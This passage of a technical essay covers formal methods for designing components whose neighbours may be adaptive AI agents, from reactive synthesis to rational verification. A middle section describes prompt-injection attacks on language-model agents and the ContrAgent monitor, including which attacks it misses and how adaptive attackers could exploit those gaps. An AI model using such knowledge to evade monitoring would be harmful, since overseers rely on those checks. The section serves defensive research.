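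Contracts face a stronger form of the Lucas critique, which in Brunnermeier's phrase "bites twice". AI agents may adapt to a new rule faster and more thoroughly than people. The usual remedy is to model the neighbours' underlying goals and limits, which should stay the same when the rule changes. An AI agent's goals and limits may be hidden in network weights that nobody can interpret, and its behaviour may change with a new prompt, further training or the expectation of oversight. Designers can still test how the agent responds to different inputs, but a model fitted under one set of conditions may fail under another. Planning for the worst case also requires some limit on what the neighbour might do. Brunnermeier is sceptical of emergency controls as well, and calls trading halts and kill switches partly an illusion.

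The paper deliberately explores an extreme scenario, and Brunnermeier thinks that AI's benefits for finance probably outweigh these risks. The trading experiments suggest that designers can learn a lot about a program without interpreting its internals. Each of Dou and colleagues' programs held a table of 46,500 numbers, and the researchers worked out its strategy by changing the price and recording the response. But they could stop the programs from learning and repeat the test as often as they liked, which a designer can rarely do with a competitor's live system.

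### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, and warned that risks would probably increase, "potentially rapidly" (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). In April, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could make market falls worse.

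Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden went further in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), warning that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same trigger and saying that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers reported for Reuters, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, that this was a potential change of approach after years in which the Bank had called existing rules sufficient.

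Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, citing a review of practitioners' views by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body. This is compatible with the Bank's worry about how quickly that use could change. A designer might reasonably assume today that few of a component's neighbours are autonomous AI traders, but should set a date to recheck that assumption.

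The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations to find out which features of AI agents cause herding. The answer may depend heavily on the kind of agent. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared AI investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Q-learning investors coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language-model investors grasped the structure of the game better but coordinated less well because their beliefs differed. An assumption that holds in tests with one kind of agent may therefore fail with the other.

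### Monitoring neighbours through tool calls

A component can at least check some assumptions while it runs. ContrAgent, the monitoring tool that Xiao and colleagues built for language-model agents, treats other agents as part of the environment. It can check what they send to the component, such as a tool result or a permission, and detect when one agent reads data that another has written. One assumption might be that a price service always returns a price from the approved exchange.

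In a test with customer-service tasks in seven fields, ContrAgent raised the agent's refusal rate for forbidden requests from 32% to 98%. The agent completed 90% of permitted tasks, down from 91% without ContrAgent. These figures mainly measure control over the agent's own actions.

A test more relevant to neighbours used *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. ContrAgent treated any value that came only from a tool's output as untrusted, and blocked actions that sent something to an untrusted target outside the task. Across 22 models, this cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted to distract the agent or change its written reply. The other 18% led the agent to make a harmful call using values that were themselves legitimate.

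The verified seller could use such a monitor to check its 0.2% assumption after every sale. If predators lowered the price by 1%, the monitor would detect the drop on the first lot and could stop the program. But the price would already have fallen, and the firm would still have nine lots to sell. For some assumptions, such as that a buyer will eventually appear, a monitor can't detect a failure until the end of a run.

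Collusion is harder to detect this way. The purchasing program's monitor can enforce a limit of $11 a part, but a price of $13 looks the same whether the sellers are colluding or their costs have risen. The monitor also cannot check how a neighbour would have responded to a different rule.

The prompt-injection test also used recorded attacks, written before ContrAgent was in place to block them. An attacker who knew ContrAgent's rules could concentrate on the kinds of attack it misses, so the 5.3% figure may be too low for neighbours that adapt to the monitor.

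## Treating every neighbour as an adversary

A designer who can't predict a neighbour can try to prove that the guarantee holds against everything the neighbour can do. *Reactive synthesis* builds components this way. The designer writes a specification, and a program either constructs a component that meets it or reports that none exists. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, traces the synthesis problem back to Alonzo Church in the 1950s and describes the usual approach of treating it as a two-player zero-sum game.

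The game takes place on a graph. Each vertex is a joint state of the component and its surroundings, and each edge is a move that one of them can make. The two players, component and environment, push a token along the edges forever, and the path it takes is the trace. The component wins if the trace satisfies the specification φ, and otherwise the environment wins. A strategy σ for the component is a *winning strategy* if

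trace(σ, τ) ∈ φ for every environment strategy τ.

The designer fixes the component's strategy σ first, so the neighbour's strategy τ can be a best response to it. The neighbour may have read the component's code, may have learned its behaviour over many rounds, or may be pursuing an unrelated goal. In every case, its strategy is one that the proof covers. This removes the difficulty with E(M), the behaviour that a component M provokes, because the designers no longer rely on evidence about how neighbours behaved towards an earlier component.

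They still assume that the graph contains every move the neighbours can make. Including extra moves is safe, because a strategy that works against a more permissive model also works in the original. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022) use this to speed up verification in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*. They wanted to prove that a voter can avoid punishment by a coercer unless she votes for a particular candidate. With five voters, the full model had 6.4 million states and the check timed out after two hours. When they replaced the rest of the system with a simpler model that allowed more behaviour, the number of states fell to about 55,000 and the check took eight seconds.

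### Unrealizable specifications

If we treat every neighbour as an adversary, many specifications have no winning strategy. For example, suppose a payment server can hold four waiting requests, and its specification is that the queue never overflows. In each round, a neighbour sends zero, one or two requests, and then the server handles one.

A synthesis program solves this game by working backwards from failure:

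1. With three requests waiting, two more make five, so the server loses.
2. With two waiting, two more make four. The server handles one, which leaves three, and three is a losing position.
3. By the same reasoning, one waiting request leads to two, and an empty queue leads to one.

Every position is losing, so the specification is *unrealizable*. A larger queue would only delay the overflow. But if the neighbour always follows a round of two requests with a round of none, a queue that starts empty never holds more than two requests. The designer then has a proof again, but it once more depends on an assumption about the neighbour.

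*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) describes how to automatically compute the weakest assumption about the neighbours that makes a given specification realizable. The designer then knows what the proof must assume, but not whether the neighbours will comply.

### GR(1) and the cleaning robot

Synthesis from general temporal logic can take time that is doubly exponential in the length of the specification. Many tools therefore accept only GR(1) specifications, which have the form

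(□◇A₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Aₘ) → (□◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Gₙ).

Here □◇S means that the trace visits the set of states S infinitely often. If all m assumptions keep recurring, all n guarantees must too. Solving such a game takes time roughly quadratic in the number of states.

*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) uses the example of a robot that cleans a flat. Assumption Aᵢ is that door i is open, and guarantee Gᵢ is that the robot is in room i. So if every door keeps opening, the robot must keep returning to every room.

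Whether the robot can do this against hostile doors depends on how it moves. Suppose it has to back away whenever it finds a door closed. A hostile door can then close each time the robot approaches and open each time it retreats. The door keeps opening, so the assumption holds, but the robot never gets in, which makes the specification unrealizable.

If the robot may wait beside a closed door, it has a winning strategy, which is to visit the rooms in a fixed order and wait at each door until it opens. Every wait ends as long as all the doors keep opening. If one door never opens again, the robot waits there forever and stops cleaning, even if all the other doors still work. It still wins, because the assumption is false and the implication is therefore true.

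### Winning without doing the job

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example of an air-traffic controller that must work correctly for up to 100 planes. Once the 101st plane arrives, the assumption is false and the controller is allowed to stop serving all of them. Serving 100 planes and delaying one would be better, but both outcomes satisfy the implication, so they count as equally correct.

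A component can also itself make the assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures one of them. For example, the cleaning robot could park where it stops a door from opening.

The verified seller's contract has the same loophole. If a synthesis program could choose the lot sizes, it could sell the whole holding in the first minute. If the price then fell by no more than the 0.2% that A allows, the proceeds would be at least 99.8% and G would hold. A larger fall would make A false, which satisfies the contract whatever the proceeds, so the contract permits a program that crashes the price.

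Real tools produce strategies like this. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) ran tests on a maze of three columns and two rows, in which a robot has to keep travelling between two opposite corners. A second robot, which can get in its way, is assumed to keep travelling between the other two corners. The standard tool slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to leave its corner, moves into that corner and stays there forever. The second robot can't return, so the assumption fails. The standard algorithm produced a blocking strategy in every version of the maze where blocking was possible.

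### Obliging games and robust strategies

*Obliging games* rule out this kind of sabotage by giving the component two objectives. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (Hausmann and Piterman, 2024) requires a strategy to satisfy a strong objective on every trace and to keep a weak objective possible, so that any finite history has some continuation that satisfies it. For GR(1), the strong objective is the usual implication and the weak one is that all the assumptions keep recurring, so the component must leave the neighbour able to satisfy the assumptions but doesn't have to make them true itself.

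Majumdar and colleagues developed environmentally friendly synthesis, a faster method for the GR(1) case. Their robot waits for the other robot to pass and then crosses the maze. In a maze with 20 rows, the blocking strategy had 64 states and took 21 seconds to compute, while the friendly strategy had 5,799 states and took 201 seconds.

No contract about traces could express this requirement, because it concerns what could have happened next as well as what did. It also depends on what the neighbour can do. Majumdar and colleagues point out that if the second robot had to go back and recharge before finishing its trip, a strategy that looks friendly on the graph could still block that robot. A designer can avoid the issue by using only assumptions that the neighbour can satisfy whatever the component does, which *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* calls ensurable. Many useful assumptions,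 including the one about the second robot, aren't ensurable.

*Robust strategies* deal with the abandoned guarantees instead. Krishna and colleagues describe a 2010 version by Bloem and others, in which the designer adds requirements such as "if at least two assumptions hold, at least two guarantees must hold". The robot then has to keep cleaning when one door jams. But the method still plans for the worst case, so adversarial doors could open two at a time and avoid the robot as before. The known method for combining robustness with the obliging condition takes doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees.

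### An adaptive strategy

In August 2026, Krishna and colleagues published a method that monitors which assumptions the neighbour fulfils. The method has an offline stage and an online stage.

A program computes a library offline, with one strategy for each subset of the assumptions. For three doors, there are eight subsets. The strategy for "doors 1 and 3" fulfils as many guarantees as possible when only those two doors keep opening. All eight strategies leave every door free to open, and none enters a state from which the original specification is no longer winnable. Computing the library takes singly exponential time.

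Online, a monitor keeps a score w for each assumption. No monitor can ever be certain that a door will keep opening, because any finite record could continue either way. The score is an estimate. It starts at 1, together with a decay rate α between 0 and 1, and changes at each step:

- If the door is open, w returns to 1 and α shrinks to λα, where λ is a constant below 1.
- If the door is closed, w falls to (1 − α)w.

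With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, a door that stays closed for the first five steps has a score of 0.03. After 20 sightings of the door open, α has shrunk to 0.06, so five closed steps lower the score only to 0.73, though a hundred would lower it to 0.002. The score converges to 1 if the door keeps opening and the time between openings never exceeds a fixed limit, and to 0 if the door stops opening.

The robot then rates each non-empty subset B of doors by

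s(B) = (lowest score in B) − max(highest score outside B, γ), where γ = 1/ln(3 + t)

and t is the number of steps so far. The term γ keeps every strategy in occasional use. A separate monitor, which tracks whether any door opens at all, gives the rating for the empty set. The robot converts each rating into a weight (1 + s)/(1 − s) and picks a strategy at random in proportion to the weights, drawing again at every step.

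For example, suppose a flat has two doors with scores of 0.95 and 0.10 after 1,000 steps, and the separate monitor is also at 0.95.

| Doors that keep opening | Rating s | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 only | 0.81 | 9.27 | 89.8% |
| Both | −0.04 | 0.91 | 8.9% |
| Door 2 only | −0.85 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| Neither | −0.90 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

Krishna and colleagues proved that, if the neighbour isn't adversarial in a sense they define, the probability of using the right strategy converges to 1 almost surely. In the part of the game where the robot ends up, no other strategy that leaves the doors free does better than this one. The guarantee covers only that part, so the robot may have made irreversible mistakes before reaching it. The robot's choices affect what the monitors record, and the records affect its choices. The proof handles this circularity by showing that every strategy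 in the library will get long uninterrupted runs infinitely often.

They tested the method on 12 small games, each with two or three assumptions. In eight of the games, their program built strategies faster than a combination of older methods. In one scheduling game it needed 46 minutes, while the older approach hadn't finished after an hour. They also report that the probability of the right strategy passed 99% within 72 to 274 steps on average.

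Those step counts don't fit the published formula. After 274 steps γ is still about 0.18, so even with perfect scores of 1 and 0, the right strategy would have a probability of at most 94%. Reaching 99% would take more than 10²⁰ steps. The tests presumably used a smaller γ, so the speed of the published version is unknown.

### A door that learns

A neighbour is non-adversarial if it meets two conditions. First, the set of assumptions it keeps fulfilling forever must be the same whichever strategy the component uses, as long as that strategy leaves all the assumptions possible. Second, against any fixed strategy, there must be a limit on the time between one fulfilment and the next. This is close to assuming that the neighbour doesn't adapt, at least in the ways that matter for the proof.

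Some learning neighbours satisfy the theorem's condition. A door controller might behave erratically for a month and then settle on opening every hour, whatever the robot does. The theorem covers this case because its condition concerns only long-run behaviour.

Suppose the controller is rewarded for airing the flat and penalised for the draught when the robot comes through. It learns by trial and error to close door 1 whenever the robot is beside it and to open it otherwise. While the robot waits there, the door's score falls, and the robot increasingly uses the strategy for a flat where door 1 is broken, so it leaves to clean the other rooms. The controller then opens the door, the door's score returns to 1, and the robot comes back, but the controller closes the door again.

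The monitors have no fixed set of fulfilled assumptions to discover, because door 1 keeps opening if the robot stays away and never opens if the robot waits. The monitor's score also falls more slowly after each sighting of the open door. It takes 11 closed steps to halve after 20 sightings and 93 after 40, so the robot tends to waste more time on each visit.

The adaptive robot loses the guarantee that plain synthesis gave it. Door 1 opens infinitely often. If the other doors do too, every assumption holds, and the robot fails to meet the specification because it never enters room 1. A robot that just waited would have met the specification, because door 1 would have stayed closed, violating the assumption that it opens infinitely often. A householder might still prefer the adaptive robot because it cleans the other rooms.

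Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They note that their definition excludes one of their own examples, a game of matching pennies in which the neighbour sees the component's choice and always picks the opposite side. Their convergence tests used a neighbour with a fixed strategy, so the tests provide no evidence about neighbours that learn.

### Negotiating assumptions between two components

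If the neighbour is another component still under design, the two can settle their assumptions in advance. For the two factory robots that share a cell, the algorithm of Anand and colleagues negotiates a contract without either robot having to reveal its full specification:

1. Each robot computes a *template* for its own moves and another for what it needs from its neighbour. A template lists moves to avoid entirely, moves to make only finitely often, and moves to keep making whenever the chance keeps recurring. The first robot might need the second to keep leaving the shared cell.
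2. Each robot adds its neighbour's requests to its own template and checks for conflicts, such as a move that it has to keep making but may make only finitely often.
3. If there is a conflict, both robots narrow their objectives. They stay within the states from which both can still succeed, and eventually stop visiting the states that either one has to leave behind. They then return to step 1.

Every round with a conflict shrinks the set of usable states, so the negotiation always ends. It finds a contract whenever some pair of strategies would satisfy both specifications. Each robot can then choose any strategy that fits its final template, and can later switch to another that fits without coordinating with the other robot.

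Anand and colleagues compared their program with an earlier one, agnes, on 120 factory layouts. Only two of the layouts were impossible, but agnes reported 44 as impossible and never finished on 16. When agnes found a solution, it was usually faster. The comparison left out layouts on which agnes crashed.

The contract requires each robot to satisfy Gᵢ ∧ (Aᵢ → Φᵢ), where Φᵢ is its own task, Aᵢ is what it requires of its neighbour and Gᵢ is what its neighbour requires of it. Because Gᵢ is outside the implication, each robot must satisfy it even if the other breaks its side of the contract.

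A factory owner who programs both robots can make sure of that. The funds North and South could negotiate a similar contract to sell slowly, but each would still recover more by breaking it.

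## Checking a component against rational neighbours

Anyone who knows what the two funds want can predict that they will break such a contract. If we know what neighbours want, we can also rule out behaviour that worst-case synthesis has to allow for. The doctoral thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car. If all the other drivers might be conspiring to kill the passenger, the safest strategy is to keep the car locked in a garage. But most drivers want to get somewhere, and a guarantee that covers only what they might do for that purpose would allow the car to leave the garage.

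*Rational verification* checks guarantees of this kind. The designer writes down each neighbour's goal instead of a model of its behaviour. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) argue in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* that goals may be easier to write down, because an exact model of a person or a complex robot can be impossible to write even when the high-level objectives are clear.

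### Some equilibria or all of them

Fix the component's strategy c and give each neighbour a payoff. The payoff can be an amount of money, or just 1 for meeting a goal and 0 for missing it. Let NE(c) be the set of neighbour strategies σ from which no neighbour can gain by changing its own strategy while c and the other neighbours stay the same. The component itself doesn't have to be playing a best response. For a property φ, there are two questions to ask:

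- **E-Nash:** does trace(c, σ) satisfy φ for *some* σ in NE(c)?
- **A-Nash:** does trace(c, σ) satisfy φ for *every* σ in NE(c)?

Worst-case synthesis requires φ to hold against every σ, so a winning strategy always passes A-Nash. A component can also pass without being a winning strategy, if the neighbours that could break φ would lose by doing so.

NE(c) depends on the component's whole strategy, including rules that never operate in ordinary trading, whereas a fixed assumption about traces does not. Attacking was a best response to the seller with the forced-sale rule but not to the seller that pauses, so only the latter passes A-Nash.

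Now suppose the verified seller depends on two market makers. If both stay in the market while it sells, they share the risk and each earns 2. A market maker who stays alone has to take all ten lots and loses 1, while one who withdraws gets 0.

| | Second stays | Second withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **First withdraws** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both stay, either would drop from 2 to 0 by withdrawing. If both withdraw, either would drop from 0 to −1 by staying. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria. Let φ be the liquidity property that both market makers stay, and suppose that the price falls by 0.2% a lot when they do and by 1% when neither does. The property passes E-Nash, because the seller recovers 98.9% in one equilibrium. It fails A-Nash, because in the other equilibrium the seller recovers 94.7%. (If the market makers could choose at random, there would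 be a third equilibrium in which each stays with probability ⅓, but the methods below consider only deterministic strategies.)

A safety guarantee needs A-Nash because the seller's designers can't choose which equilibrium occurs. E-Nash is the right question for someone who can instruct all the players, such as the owner of a warehouse full of robots. It's also a useful first test, since a property that fails E-Nash won't hold in any equilibrium.

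If a market maker who stayed alone earned 1 instead of losing 1, staying would be better whatever the other did. Both staying would then be the only equilibrium, so the liquidity property would pass A-Nash. It would still fail against an adversary, who could withdraw even though staying would earn more.

### Searching for a trace that punishment can sustain

When a game goes on forever, each player has infinitely many strategies, so no program can go through the equilibria one by one. The usual algorithm searches for traces instead. Players can keep each other on a trace by threatening to punish anyone who leaves it. Brice and colleagues state that a trace can result from a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player could do better by leaving it at some point and facing the harshest punishment the others can inflict.

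Suppose the market makers choose again every day and care about their average daily profit in the long run. The check has two steps:

1. Work out what each market maker can secure when the other punishes it. The harshest punishment is to withdraw for good. The best reply is to withdraw too, so each can secure 0.
2. Search for a trace that violates the liquidity property and still gives each market maker an average of at least 0.

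Withdrawing every day gives exactly 0, so the property fails. The search can also find less obvious failures, such as one where both market makers turn up on one day in ten, for an average of 0.2 each, and each threatens to leave for good if the other departs from the pattern.

This check would also catch the tacit collusion that threatened the purchasing program. If the program buys from its two suppliers every week, a supplier that undercuts a price of $13 can expect a price war, which would leave that supplier with at most the competitive profit. Both suppliers earn more by charging $13, so the algorithm reports that price as an equilibrium and the $11 limit fails A-Nash.

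*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for goals that a player either meets or misses. The program goes through every possible set of winners. For each loser, it computes the states from which all the other players together can stop that loser from reaching its goal. It then discards every move that would let a loser escape from those states by acting differently. If the remaining graph contains a path on which all the winners meet their goals, that path comes from an equilibrium. For E-Nash, the path must also satisfy φ. For A-Nash, the program searches for an equilibrium that satisfies "not φ". Any such equilibrium is a counterexample, and the program can output the strategies that produce it.

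### The EVE tool

Gutierrez and colleagues implemented this algorithm in a program called EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment). The user describes each agent as a module that lists the variables it controls and its available moves, then adds a goal in temporal logic. EVE translates the goals into automata, combines them with the modules into one game and runs the search. The running time grows polynomially with the number of states, exponentially with the number of players and doubly exponentially with the length of the goals.

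One example of an E-Nash question involves two robots on a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles. Each robot must reach the opposite corner and must move at every step. In one layout, both robots can wait safely by moving back and forth between two squares, and there is an equilibrium in which both arrive without a crash. In another layout, only one robot can wait this way, and no such equilibrium exists.

An A-Nash example concerns servers that hold copies of the same data. Each server can either serve clients or "gossip", which means exchanging updates with the others, and its goal is to gossip infinitely often. EVE confirmed that in every Nash equilibrium at least one server keeps returning to its clients. This case is easier than that of the market makers, where neither can earn 2 without the other's help. A server's goal, as written, only requires it to keep entering gossip mode, which it can do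 whatever the others do, so threats can't sustain an equilibrium in which servers miss their goals.

The researchers chose their case studies mainly to measure speed, and EVE outperformed two older tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, as the systems grew. More worryingly, the older tools could find an equilibrium in one model and none in another with identical behaviour, so a designer could get a different result just by modelling the same system differently. EVE avoids this by making strategies depend on the players' past actions.

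### How hard the check is

The amount of computation the check needs depends heavily on how the designer expresses the neighbours' goals. A *parity* goal assigns a number to every state, and the player wins if the lowest number that keeps recurring is even. Parity goals can encode any goal about which events keep recurring, including GR(1) goals. A *mean-payoff* goal concerns a long-run average, such as the market makers' average daily profit. An *energy* goal requires a running total, such as fuel or money, never to fall below zero.

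The first two rows of the table come from *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) and are for properties written in linear temporal logic (LTL). The other rows come from Brice's thesis and are for properties of the same type as the goals, such as a minimum average payoff for the component. The last column is for a stricter kind of equilibrium, explained below, which Gutierrez and colleagues did not analyse.

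| Neighbours' goals | Every Nash equilibrium | Every subgame-perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | – |
| GR(1) | PSPACE-complete | – |
| Parity | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Mean payoff | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Energy | Undecidable | Undecidable |

A 2EXPTIME-complete problem needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but it may take a very long time. For a coNP-complete problem, a program can quickly confirm a violation given the right evidence, but no known method always finds that evidence quickly.

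*Undecidable* means that no program can answer every case. This matters for a market maker that must never run out of capital, because that is an energy goal. Brice proved the result by building games in which the players' totals act as the counters of a simple computer, so checking the property amounts to predicting whether the computer ever stops. For Nash equilibria, a program can still search for a violation and will eventually find one if it exists, but it may run forever if the component is safe. A designer can avoid this by capping the totals, which makes the number of states finite but possibly enormous.

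Gutierrez and colleagues also found that E-Nash takes only polynomial time if both the goals and the property are GR(1) formulas and the number of players is fixed. This result doesn't directly apply to safety guarantees, because A-Nash requires a search for an equilibrium that satisfies "not φ", and the negation of a GR(1) formula generally isn't a GR(1) formula.

If the designer already has a complete strategy for every player, checking whether those strategies form an equilibrium is much easier. Brice and colleagues showed that this check takes polynomial time for parity and mean-payoff goals. A designer could use it to test whether the participants in a published protocol have any reason to depart from the protocol.

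### Threats that nobody would carry out

Suppose the market makers play once, but the second decides after seeing the first's choice. The second announces that it will withdraw whatever happens. The first then withdraws too, since it would lose 1 by staying alone. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so the liquidity property still fails A-Nash. But the second's threat is *non-credible*, because if the first did stay, the second would earn 2 by staying and 0 by withdrawing.

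Requiring a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes it, because the players' strategies must then form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the strategies themselves never produce. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game, the second market maker copies the first and the first stays, so the liquidity property holds.

To compute these equilibria, Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2021), in *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games*, introduced the *negotiation function*. It starts from what each player can secure under the harshest punishment and then repeatedly removes threats that would cost the punishers too much:

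1. The first market maker can secure 0. Once the first has stayed, the second can secure 2.
2. From then on, the second will not accept less than 2 after the first has stayed, so it can't threaten to withdraw. The first can now secure 2 as well.
3. The trace on which both withdraw gives the first only 0, so it drops out.

The amounts stop rising here, and the traces that meet them are exactly those of subgame-perfect equilibria. In other games the amounts never stop rising. Brice's thesis has an example in which they go 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2 without reaching it. The algorithm for mean-payoff games therefore guesses the final amounts and checks them.

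A component that passes only the subgame-perfect check depends on its neighbours staying rational after a surprise. That may be a reasonable assumption about people, who can reconsider, but it's less reasonable about software, which will carry out a threat even at a loss if its owner programmed it to and nobody intervenes. The seller with the forced-sale rule dumped its remaining lots at a loss in this way. If the second market maker is a program that always withdraws, the first should treat its threat to withdraw as credible.

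### Passing because no rational response exists

If NE(c) is empty, the component passes A-Nash no matter how it behaves, because any statement about all members of an empty set is true. With deterministic strategies, this can happen even in simple games, such as one in which two players choose simultaneously and the first wins if their choices match, while the second wins if they differ. EVE can test separately whether any equilibrium exists, and a designer should always run that test alongside A-Nash.

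Nash equilibria always exist in Brice's turn-based mean-payoff games, but subgame-perfect equilibria may not. I recast the standard example as two market makers who take turns deciding whether to end a joint arrangement. The table shows each one's average daily profit.

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ever ends it | 0 | 3 |
| First ends it | 1 | 1 |
| Second ends it | 2 | 2 |

No pair of strategies is subgame-perfect:

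1. Whenever it is the second market maker's turn, the equilibrium has to lead to the second ending the arrangement. If neither ever ended it, the first would get 0 and would rather end it for 1. If the first were going to end it, the second would get 1 and would rather act beforehand for 2.
2. The first therefore never ends it, because waiting for the second brings 2 instead of 1.
3. But if the first never ends it, the second can get 3 by never ending it either, which contradicts step 1.

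If a component whose guarantee is false on every trace is added to this game, it still passes the subgame-perfect check, because there is no equilibrium in which the guarantee could fail. Brice calls this the "temptation of chaos", since a component can pass by leaving its neighbours without any stable response. A component with unlimited memory could even be designed to do this, by rewarding a neighbour for waiting longer but not for waiting forever. However long the neighbour planned to wait, it would gain by waiting one more round.

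Brice's repair uses approximate equilibria. In an *ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, whatever has happened so far. Brice proved that every mean-payoff game has a smallest ε for which such an equilibrium exists, and the repaired check requires the property to hold in every equilibrium for that ε. In the example, the smallest ε is 1. In one of the approximate equilibria, each market maker ends the arrangement at its first opportunity, since the first market maker could gain only 1 by waiting. The useless component now fails the check, as it should. The repaired check is somewhat harder than the original because a program has to find the smallest ε by binary search, solving an NP problem at each step, and then solve one more to test the property.

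An ε of 1 is large in this game, because it allows the first market maker to ignore a chance to double its profit from 1 to 2. The check covers the responses closest to rational, but the neighbours may not be willing to forgo that much profit and might keep changing their strategies instead.

*The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) studies another way to avoid the problem, the *weak* subgame-perfect equilibrium, which only has to withstand deviations that change a player's strategy in finitely many places. Such equilibria always exist in mean-payoff games, and deciding whether one exists with payoffs in a given range is NP-complete. In the example, it is a weak equilibrium for the first market maker to always wait and the second to end the arrangement at once. The second could gain by staying forever, but that would take infinitely many changes to its strategy.

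The two repairs can give different results. For example, the property "somebody eventually ends the arrangement" holds in every weak equilibrium, because otherwise the first market maker would gain by ending the arrangement, which takes a single change. But the property fails the ε check, because staying forever is also an approximate equilibrium, since the first market maker could gain only 1 by leaving. The ε check is stricter here, and the weak check leaves out a deviation that would earn the second market maker an extra 1 a day forever. That approximate equilibria exist for every ε above zero if players can randomise is still a conjecture.

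### Goals, actions and coalitions

All these methods take the players, their possible actions and their goals as given. A mistake in any of these assumptions can make a correct calculation useless.

Suppose the first market maker has secretly bet on a fall in the price and earns an extra 3 whenever it withdraws. Withdrawing gives it 3, more than the 2 it could earn by staying. The second market maker then withdraws as well, so the liquidity property fails even E-Nash, although the designers' table would still show two equilibria.

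If a neighbour's goal is unknown, the designer can give it the same payoff on every trace. It then never has a reason to deviate, so the check has to cover everything it might do, while the other neighbours remain rational. Brice does this with a fictional player called Demon, who makes any choices that the component's specification leaves open, so that the check covers every permitted version of the component. Treating a neighbour this way can make the component fail the check because of something the neighbour would never want to do.

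Mistakes about actions are harder to guard against. In worst-case synthesis, a designer who isn't sure whether a neighbour can make some move can safely include it, but when neighbours are assumed to be rational, an extra move can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose the seller's designers assume each market maker can post a small quote, which earns 1 whatever the other does and gives the other as much support as staying. Withdrawing is then never a best response, since the small quote always earns more, and both-stay is the only equilibrium. If real market makers can't post such a quote, both-withdraw is still an equilibrium and the seller has passed by mistake. Leaving out a real move can be just as misleading, for example if market makers can stay in the market but quote a price that nobody would accept.

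The models also assume that every player sees every move, but market makers rarely see each other's full positions. Gutierrez and colleagues note that with hidden information and more than two players, even the existence of an equilibrium is undecidable.

Finally, a Nash equilibrium only guarantees that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the purchasing program buys parts only once, and competition keeps the price at or below $11 in every equilibrium. The program passes A-Nash, but its two suppliers could still agree to charge $13, and both would earn more.

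Brice's thesis proposes *strong secure equilibria* for such cases, in which no coalition can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members. The suppliers' agreement harms the purchaser but neither supplier, so competition at $11 is not a strong secure equilibrium. For parity goals, deciding whether a strong secure equilibrium with given payoffs exists is PSPACE-complete, while the same question for Nash equilibria is NP-complete. The definition compares each member's own payoff before and after the deviation, so it misses a coalition that harms one member and compensates it afterwards, unless the designer has included the payment among the possible moves.

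## Building a component for rational neighbours

A designer whose component fails A-Nash can change it and run the check again. *Rational synthesis* automates this search. The designer supplies the property φ and each neighbour's goal, and a program either constructs a component that works with rational neighbours or reports that none exists. There are two forms of the problem:

- **Cooperative:** find a component that passes E-Nash (φ holds in *some* equilibrium).
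- **Non-cooperative:** find a component that passes A-Nash (φ holds in *every* equilibrium).

Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig introduced the cooperative form of rational synthesis in *Rational Synthesis* (2009), and Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi later introduced the non-cooperative form. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) calls these the optimistic and pessimistic settings.

Fisman and her co-authors give the example of two agents in a file-sharing network. Each agent's goal is to keep downloading forever, which it can do only while the other uploads, and neither gains anything by uploading. Worst-case synthesis fails here because an adversary would never upload. But suppose the first agent announces that it will play tit for tat. It always tries to download, uploads in the first step, and from then on uploads exactly when the second agent uploaded one step earlier. The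 second agent can now keep downloading only if it keeps uploading, so every best response satisfies the first agent's goal. Tit for tat therefore solves even the non-cooperative problem.

### A small game with a helpful dealer

Suppose the verified seller wants to sell its whole holding to a single dealer for at least 98% of the starting value. The game has three steps:

1. The seller picks dealer P or dealer Q.
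2. P bids either 99% or 97%. Q can only bid 97%.
3. The seller must accept.

P is filling an order for a client who will pay either price, so P's only goal is to get the shares.

| Seller picks | Dealer's best responses | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|
| P | Bid 99% or bid 97% | 99% or 97% |
| Q | Bid 97% | 97% |

Picking P and suggesting a bid of 99% solves the cooperative problem, because P gets the shares either way and so has no reason to deviate. The non-cooperative problem has no solution, because a bid of 97% is also a best response for P and picking Q always fails.

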